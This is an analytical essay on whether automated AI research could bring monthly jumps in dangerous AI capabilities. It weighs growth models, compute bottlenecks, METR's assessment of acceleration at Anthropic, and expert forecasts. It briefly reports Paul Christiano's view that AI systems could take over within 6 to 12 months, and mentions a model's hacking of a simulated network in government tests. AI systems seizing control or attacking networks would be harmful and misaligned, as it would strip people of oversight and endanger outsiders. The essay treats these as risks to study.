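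The models also treat researchers as interchangeable. Ord points out that an equation in which better software only allows more copies to run describes an "efficiency explosion", since none of the researchers gets smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Chan and colleagues similarly note that a vast number of mediocre researchers might never replace one genius. If so, the estimates of r could understate the strength of the real loop. But the equation also leaves out the time and computing power that experiments and training runs need, which are the main reasons to expect a slower pace.

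Finally, the calculation starts from today's pace, as if the arrival of millions of AI researchers made no immediate difference. Forethought expects a large one. Its ballpark guess is that software, which in 2025 was doubling in efficiency about every six months, would double every month or two once AI did all the research. If progress sped up sixfold at the start, and the other inputs stayed the same, it would reach the twelvefold pace needed for monthly jumps seven weeks later. But the same formula gives absurd results when applied to the sudden increase in researchers. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase would make progress about 16,000 times faster overnight. Economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, so there is little reason to trust them with a sudden thousandfold change.

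An early burst of progress would matter even if r turned out to be below 1. Forethought works through a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. Measured against the old doubling time of six months, Mythos-level moments would arrive about every two months at first and every six or seven months by the end of that year. A government would have to deal with several of them in that year, even though there would be no intelligence explosion and the jumps would never become monthly.

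## The case that compute and slow experiments would hold the pace down

The growth model leaves out the chips and time researchers need to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues list four obstacles that could slow even a company with millions of AI researchers: too little computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation, ideas that get harder to find, and long training runs.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows how even a small bottleneck can limit a speed-up. If AI does nine tenths of the work instantly and the last tenth takes as long as before, a year's progress still takes a tenth of a year, so the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold. A twelvefold speed-up is possible only if the part that nobody can shorten takes less than one twelfth of today's calendar time (8.3%, or about one month a year). In practice, the fixed part would have to be much smaller. At 8%, everything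 else would have to go 276 times faster, and at 5%, about 29 times faster.

### Scarce compute for experiments

Sceptics argue that nobody can tell from first principles which ideas in machine learning will work. Researchers have to run the experiment, and past a certain point more researchers only means a longer queue for the chips. Tom Davidson, who thinks an explosion is plausible, considers this the best objection to it and tries to answer it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a formula that economists apply to factories:

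Y = (a·L^ρ + (1−a)·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour and K is computing power, all set to 1 at today's level. The weight a is the importance of labour, which Davidson puts at 0.5. The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other, so adding labour while K stays at 1 can raise Y only up to a ceiling. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and Y approaches (1−a)^(1/ρ).

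| ρ | Highest possible speed-up | Labour needed for a twelvefold pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | out of reach |
| −0.4 | about 6 | out of reach |
| −0.2 | 32 | about 2,100 times today's |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | about 330 times today's |
| 0 | no limit | 144 times today's |

Monthly jumps therefore require ρ to be above about −0.28. If ρ is −0.2, a company with 2,000 researchers would need the equivalent of four million. OpenAI might be able to run that many AI researchers, but they would use chips that their experiments also need.

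Epoch AI, in a post that Davidson quotes, borrowed an estimate of ρ from American manufacturing, about −0.4, which would rule out a twelvefold pace. Davidson replies that the data behind such estimates usually cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. Davidson also argues that these estimates measure the effect of more workers, while AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the typical one. Davidson finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

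Davidson is right to distrust the comparison with factories. But his own range doesn't guarantee a twelvefold pace, because the ceiling also depends on a. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If a is one third, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to less than 8.

### Two estimates from the same companies

The first direct estimates for AI research come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They gathered 27 data points on staff, pay, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, then looked at how the companies' purchases changed with prices. They report the result as σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ), and there is no ceiling if σ is above 1.

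Computing power became far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This suggests that it can replace labour, and σ is 2.58. But Whitfill and Wu also counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, instead of raw computing power. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages because the models kept growing, yet the companies spent a larger share on them, which suggests that they could not do without them. On this measure, σ is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they get extra experiments.

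Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful because Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The first estimate depends heavily on how chip prices are calculated. Another method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, though with *a* at 0.5 it would still put the ceiling above 300.

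Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and compare the results, or at least ask managers which they would rather have. Nobody has published such an experiment.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The two estimates differ because they measure different things, and it matters a lot which of those things limits progress. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a key crux is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones.

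If they do, the shortage of computing power partly solves itself. Doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments, at a given level of capability, on the same chips. Forethought argues that this undermines the sceptics' calculation, which holds one of the inputs fixed. AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop failing ones early and work more on improvements that need few experiments, such as the tools around a model.

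A sceptic can answer that only large experiments matter, and that these grow along with the models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips. Yet progress did not slow, as it should have if such experiments were the bottleneck.

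Anson Ho of Epoch AI reads that history differently, suggesting that much of the measured progress came from a few old ideas whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. In one set of experiments, replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed 6.3-fold in very small runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. Extrapolated to the largest runs, the total savings exceed 20,000-fold, mostly from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. On this reading, progress continued because the runs kept growing. If computing power stayed fixed, even a million brilliant researchers might not have the larger runs in which their best ideas would help most.

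The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, so it is weak evidence. Ho also notes that models had recently improved substantially without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. He still expects strong bottlenecks. Companies also can't easily overcome them by buying more compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to build it.

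The two sides give surprisingly similar odds. Davidson puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10 to 40%, and Ho gives about 15% for progress of that size. If software normally doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, an improvement that large would require about six times today's pace. Both should therefore consider a full year at twelve times today's pace even less likely, although it could happen for a shorter time.

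### Tasks that resist automation

Even with unlimited chips, people might still limit the pace. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of the CSET workshop, describes two ways this could happen. AI might write the code and run the experiments but be unable to plan a research programme, so the whole process would have to wait for people. Or people might keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. In the second case, progress could still be very fast with people at the centre of it. But if it were twelve times as fast, they would have a month to do their share of a year's worth of progress.

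By August 2026, Anthropic had largely handed over only 26% of its research work to AI. If the other 74% took 74% of the time and AI didn't speed it up at all, Anthropic's research could speed up by at most a factor of 1.35. The real limit is higher, because AI also helps with work that people direct. But some of the remaining work is still hard for AI. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails at some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

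Partial automation could also produce a burst of progress that soon ends, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training needs two procedures that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then even cutting that one's use to zero would only halve the total. AI is likely to help most where it can check its work with little computing power, for example in making a model run faster, and least where a test requires training a large model with a new design.

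The usual reply is that the human share will keep shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model in which a 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent. Suppose these tasks start at 50% of the total and take up the same share of calendar time. Their share has to shrink sixfold to get below 8.3%. That takes a sixfold improvement in AI if μ is 1, a 36-fold improvement if μ is 0.5, and a nearly 1,300-fold improvement if μ is 0.25. Nobody has measured μ. The rapid rise in Anthropic's figure gives the reply some support, but companies presumably automate the easiest work first.

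Evidence of this kind may not persuade either side. Toner and colleagues found that some experts at the workshop saw bottlenecks where others saw sources of future growth. For example, models that struggle with a mouse and keyboard might lack general intelligence, or they might just need better software tools. The disagreement could last until shortly before full automation, because the hardest tasks have the fewest good tests.

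### Ideas that get harder to find

In the growth model, progress accelerates only if r, the returns to research, is above 1. This condition already allows for diminishing returns, but it assumes that research effort grows as fast as the software does. Whitfill and Wu examine what happens if computing power is fixed instead. If σ is above 1, r still only has to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the effort grows, so if that share is one half, r has to be above 2. Chan and colleagues use an average estimate of 1.39 for r. If σ is below 1, acceleration can continue indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

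Chan's remark would hold even if the burst were temporary, and a temporary burst is still possible when σ is below 1, but it might be short. If a company reached the ceiling of 32 at once, its research effort couldn't grow any further, but ideas would keep getting harder to find. With the β of 1.01 that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling of software efficiency halves the pace. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months today, progress would fall below twelve times today's pace after about ten days. By then the company would have made the progress that takes about six months at today's pace, which is less than one Mythos-level moment.

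This rough calculation combines numbers from different models, but it shows that a high ceiling isn't enough to sustain monthly jumps. A company would also have to keep reducing the compute each experiment needs. If experiments become more efficient as fast as software improves, both inputs grow, the ceiling disappears, and an r above 1 is enough again.

Better data might offer another way around the problem. Cunningham and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of that progress can happen only once, such as filtering the rubbish out of internet text. But developers now also train models on automatically marked practice problems, which AI can help write. At the CSET workshop, an employee of a leading company described using internal AI tools to make about a thousand such training environments, far more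 than he could have made alone. If these environments keep teaching models new skills, progress would depend less on rare insights, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer.

### Long training runs

Training runs can already last three months or more, and Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense while chips and software are improving quickly.

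A company could still release a new model every month by starting a training run each month on a third of its chips. But each model would rest on ideas at least three months old, and at a twelvefold pace, three months would bring three years of progress at today's rate. Each model could also help design only those models whose training began after its own had finished. According to Ord, acceleration depends on how long it takes to train a model and use it to design the next one. He thinks this time probably has a minimum, which would prevent the pace from rising towards infinity.

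A three-month minimum for each training run would not by itself prevent progress from averaging twelve times today's pace. Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to fourfold if every year of progress required one such run, but this assumes that each run brings no more progress than it does now. If four runs a year each brought three years of progress, the average would be twelvefold. Governments would then face three years of progress every three months instead of one year of progress every month. That could be harder to handle, because there would be fewer intermediate models to learn from.

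Companies could also shorten the runs by training more efficiently, Forethought argues. To fit the loop into a month, a run might have to take three weeks, about a quarter of the present time. On the same chips, that allows a quarter of the computation, and two doublings in software efficiency would make up the difference. Two doublings take nine months at today's pace but only three weeks at a twelvefold pace. So training time looks like the least serious of the four obstacles once progress is fast, provided that better software can replace scale. It matters more at the beginning, when the company has to wait months for each improved researcher.

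A jump may not need a new training run, because developers can train an existing model further or give it better tools. One estimate collected by Epoch AI is that a single innovation of this kind is usually worth 5 to 30 times as much training compute. For the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the gain was equivalent to about ten times the compute on some science and mathematics tests. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency tenfold, a 5- to 30-fold gain is worth roughly 5 to 11 months of overall progress. A Mythos-level moment every month requires about eight months of such progress each month, so one good innovation could be enough for a month's jump in a domain where it works well.

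Whether a company could repeat this every month is much less certain. Some of these loops can take only seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites the software around itself. Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far further training can go. These methods could plausibly fill a month or two between new models, but a long series of monthly jumps would probably need new models.

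## What the evidence shows about the speed of AI research

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. They publish much less on how much faster their models improve as a result, which Chan's scenario depends on. AI could do much of the research without models improving much faster, because the remaining human work or the supply of chips may limit progress.

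### How much of the work AI does

HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in the second quarter of 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures measure the quantity of code, which is a poor guide to its value. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

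A better measure is the share of research work that Claude completes with only high-level supervision. Anthropic introduced it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026) uses the word "leads" for such work in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

The share of the work that Claude leads rose steeply, from 1% in March to 26% in August, but two data points are too few to determine the shape of the curve. If the share keeps growing by five percentage points a month, Claude will lead half of the work by January 2027 and all of it by November 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technology often does, Claude was already leading half by early October 2026 and will lead 90% in January 2027. In either case, the last few percent could take far longer.

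*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. People cannot check that much work. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Wilmers and colleagues, who studied the company from the inside, call human attention the bottleneck.

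OpenAI's numbers are broadly similar. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's agents do three days of work for every day its researchers do. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

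The intern can sometimes finish several days' work, but its performance is uneven. OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a finished model).

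Some OpenAI researchers nevertheless use up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day. At $150 an hour, that would pay for about 150 hours of human work. The company evidently thinks its heaviest users get a lot in return, although the computing may cost it less than the price suggests.

AI also writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind. But about 88% of code changes in October still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). These percentages can't be compared across companies because each company counts something different.

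### How much faster the models improve

The best evidence on the pace of AI research comes from METR, the non-profit that tested an early version of Mythos Preview. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

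For its main measurement, METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since then, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's overall judgement is also that progress is about twice as fast for well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

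Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor dropped to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores showed, so that part of the later rise was only scores catching up with ability. If so, the true factor is probably closer to 1.4. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's own scores may be the better guide.

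METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

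Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. METR took no payment for the work. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

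The gaps in the evidence matter most for forecasting. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be important evidence against the view that a chip shortage will hold the pace down. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it.

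Outsiders had little chance of seeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models make that harder to believe. The acceleration did not surprise Mowshowitz, but it surprised others. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

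Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. "Less than 2" would be true of both 1.2 and 1.97, but the public would draw very different conclusions from the two numbers.

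A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in October. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).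 He used the term broadly, to include AI that assists human scientists.

Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might be contributing a lot just to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu was partly talking about a faster release schedule, and a company can divide the same progress among more releases. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measurement. It also suggests that Anthropic's factor of 2 may not hold for the whole industry, which would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers.

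### How much faster the researchers work

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

The growth of training compute did not speed up, so software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. If researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally to software progress, the boost to research labour has to be the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost must be larger after several months. Cotra roughly estimates a boost of 10, equivalent to researchers doing ten days of work each day.

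Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. Their report is weak support, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a controlled trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial, developers from the same group were about 18% faster with AI, but the margin of error included a slowdown. The later trial probably missed the largest gains, because some developers who expected to gain most from AI may have stayed out.

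Survey estimates fall in between. METR (2026) published a survey in May in which the median participant thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR expects speed to overstate value. Someone who works three times as fast will probably spend the extra time on less important tasks, which would explain part of the gap. METR also gave some reasons to doubt the size of both estimates.

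When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it described a fourfold productivity gain among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Cotra's estimate for October is more than twice that speedup. Either the models improved enormously in six months, or one of the two assessments is wrong. Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour mattered more, a smaller boost would be enough.

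### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Chips for experiments are scarce, so an AI researcher that wastes less of their capacity is more useful than one that only writes code quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while the same coding agent always runs them, which separates research judgement from programming skill.

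Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the best model then must have been about a quarter as efficient as the best expert attempts. If a company got the same gain in all its research, it would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. Assuming labour and experiments are equally important, software progress would speed up by a factor of about 1.5 (the square root of 2.3), which is substantial but still far from twelvefold.

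The advantage's growth is more striking than its current size. If it keeps doubling every three months, it will reach 4.6 in three months and about 37 in a year. That growth can't continue for long, because some questions need a minimum amount of computing however well someone designs the experiment. The recruited experts may also be worse at choosing experiments than the people who do it at the leading companies.

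Inventing a new method seems to be much harder for AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to find a new training technique. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. None of the agents had seen the paper on that method. Their best efforts achieved 15% of its gains, although they spent thousands of dollars on experiments.

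The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models, because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had worked and didn't count the many researchers who tried something else and failed. A single technique is also a small sample. But an intelligence explosion would need AI to find successful ideas repeatedly, so 15% is a poor result even allowing for these limitations.

The agents did no better on a task that people had already worked on extensively. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models the record version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each for computing. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% gain in speed takes people 16 hours and costs $2,500,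 so $10,000 worth of human work would have made the training about 4% faster.

Anthropic's own demonstrations look much better. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one from April 2026, in which nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours and closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. In another experiment, Claude chose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Its success rate against the human researcher's judgement rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April.

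These results are compatible because the tasks required different skills. The nine agents had a score to improve and could try one idea after another. TasteVal's tasks are open-ended, but someone else has chosen the question. In Epoch AI's test, the agents had to come up with an idea that changed how training works, and they did worst at that. Companies need all of these skills, but much of their daily work requires the easier ones. So AI can plausibly double the pace of progress while still being poor at inventing new methods.

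The tests are also becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that public models' research abilities were rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

### The spread of forecasts

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from forecasters, many of whom shortened their timelines after METR's assessment. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines dramatically. By Mowshowitz's account, it sees at least a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that could take over AI research, will arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50% but would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

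Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, is more alarmed. He predicts very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until safety and security are much better. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line from 1% to 26% gives a similar result.

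The Forecasting Research Institute's panels expect much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events.

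The two-decade gap is partly due to the question the panels were asked, which also covered other occupations. AI could take over AI research long before it outdoes the best lawyers, managers and teachers. The panels also answered in April and May, months before METR's assessment. But much of the gap reflects real disagreement, because someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 would hardly expect AI to take until 2047 to outdo the best people in those other occupations.

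In interviews in August and September 2025, 20 of 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The 25 researchers agreed that AI agents would gradually turn from assistants into independent developers, but disagreed about what would happen after that and when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

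The short forecasts from November are only partly independent of one another, because several forecasters changed their minds in response to the same assessment of one company. None of them could read the assessment's most important evidence unless Anthropic had shown it to them. If the true speed-up is 1.4, many of the forecast dates will move later together.

### How far it is to twelvefold

METR's factor of 1.9 compares Anthropic's progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Chan's rate of one Mythos-level moment a year is for 2026 and already includes that acceleration. Monthly moments would therefore require a further twelvefold speedup, making progress about 23 times as fast as in METR's baseline period.

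Cotra's method gives a rough estimate of what this would take. If half of the earlier progress came from software and training compute keeps growing as before, software would have to improve about 45 times as fast as in the baseline period. AI would have to multiply research labour by about 2,000, compared with about 10 today. The true number would be higher because ideas would get harder to find. If extra labour is a poor substitute for experiments, no amount of labour would be enough.

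When this could happen depends on how the pace changes from here, and a single measured increase is consistent with very different futures. The table assumes that the pace rose by the measured factor over the year to October 2026. In the last row, the pace follows the growth model's curve for a fully automated loop, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Pace after October 2026 | Twelvefold if the factor was 1.9 | Twelvefold if it was 1.4 |
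|---|---|---|
| Stays at its new level | never | never |
| Rises by the same factor every year | 2030 | 2034 |
| Follows the growth model's curve | late 2027 | early 2029 |

The last row has the weakest support, because the curve assumes that people lead none of the research, and they still lead most of it. The first row would fit DeepMind's steady index, or a single step up around the time of Mythos. AI is doing a growing share of the work, which makes it hard to believe that the pace will stay the same. An outcome between the first two rows and the third therefore seems most likely for the next year or so.

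Early evidence will not show which row is right. With a factor of 1.9, the pace in April 2027 would be the same as in October 2026 in the first row, about 1.4 times as fast in the second and about 1.8 times as fast in the third. Even with a full year of data and eleven weeks of inside access, METR's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

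## Whether faster research would mean jumps in new domains

Chan's remark describes AI models gaining a dangerous new skill every month. For that to happen, faster AI research would have to make models better at much more than writing software, which they already do well.

### Why progress might spread, and where it might stop

AI companies now mostly train general models rather than a separate model for each field. A model that gets better at following a long argument, using tools and noticing its own mistakes will get better at many jobs at once. Mythos Preview, for example, became good at hacking even though Anthropic had not set out to train it for that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes the idea furthest, predicting that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Jack Clark of Anthropic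 told economists and officials in October to expect rapid change, because AI had begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*).

AI models can practice most easily on problems where a computer can check the answer. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. The original was too long for a person to read, but nobody had to, because the checker can confirm that the shorter version is still a proof.

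Results can spread between domains, as skills can. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially more time as it gets bigger. Five weeks later, this purely theoretical result had led to new attacks on a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mentions them in a footnote. The attacks are only slightly faster than exponential, so they don't endanger anyone yet, but hardly anyone preparing for jumps in cryptography would have been watching 3-SAT.

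In biology, laboratory work soon limits progress. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In early October nobody yet knew what the new system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Researchers have to make the enzymes and test them to find out, and using more agents won't make cells grow faster.

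Other fields have too little data to learn from, or goals that are hard to score. No program can score a peace negotiation or a plan to reorganise a hospital. It may take several years to find out whether the plan worked, and people will still disagree about why.

The next jumps are therefore most likely in fields where computers can check answers quickly. This is a problem for the "new domains" part of Chan's remark, because it is hard to think of a dozen such fields in which outsiders could also get hurt. Hacking and cryptography are two, and financial trading may be another. One new domain a month would use them up within a year, after which jumps would have to recur in the same fields or wait for laboratory work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warns against reasoning from lists like this, because AI will gain capabilities that nobody thought of in advance. The warning is fair, and the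 path from 3-SAT to encryption is a small example. But unforeseen domains would also need a quick way to check answers to produce a jump every month.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds in 82%. Users would find that a tool that usually failed now usually works, although the model was already good at every step.

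The effect is stronger for longer tasks. In this table, the model starts with a 10% error rate per step, which halves every six months:

| Month | Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 6 | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 97.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 18 | 98.75% | 78% | 28% |
| 24 | 99.4% | 88% | 53% |

Anyone who tested the model only on the 100-step task would see almost nothing for a year and then a breakthrough.

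Mythos Preview's attack on a simulated company network in the British government's tests is a bit like this, because it takes 32 steps. If every step were equally hard, a model that succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts would complete each step 96.3% of the time, and the newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10, would do so 98.4% of the time. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the success rate.

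Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can sometimes repair a mistake, both of which weaken the calculation. But the ability to repair mistakes strengthens the case for jumps in several domains. A model that catches and repairs half of its errors in effect halves its error rate, which would raise its success on the 20-step task from 12% to 36%. Self-correction is useful in almost every field, so one improvement in it could make long tasks feasible in many fields at about the same time.

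Faster research would compress the whole curve. If errors halve every six months, a model takes about 20 months to get from 90% to 99%, or seven weeks at twelve times the pace. Under the same assumption, a task five times as long reaches a given success rate about 14 months later at the normal pace and five weeks later at the twelvefold pace, which gives a rough spacing between jumps. These intervals are close to Chan's yearly and monthly jumps, but the match is partly luck, since nobody has measured how quickly such errors fall across domains. Still, a government could face a series of sudden jumps even if progress were smooth.

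### The record since April

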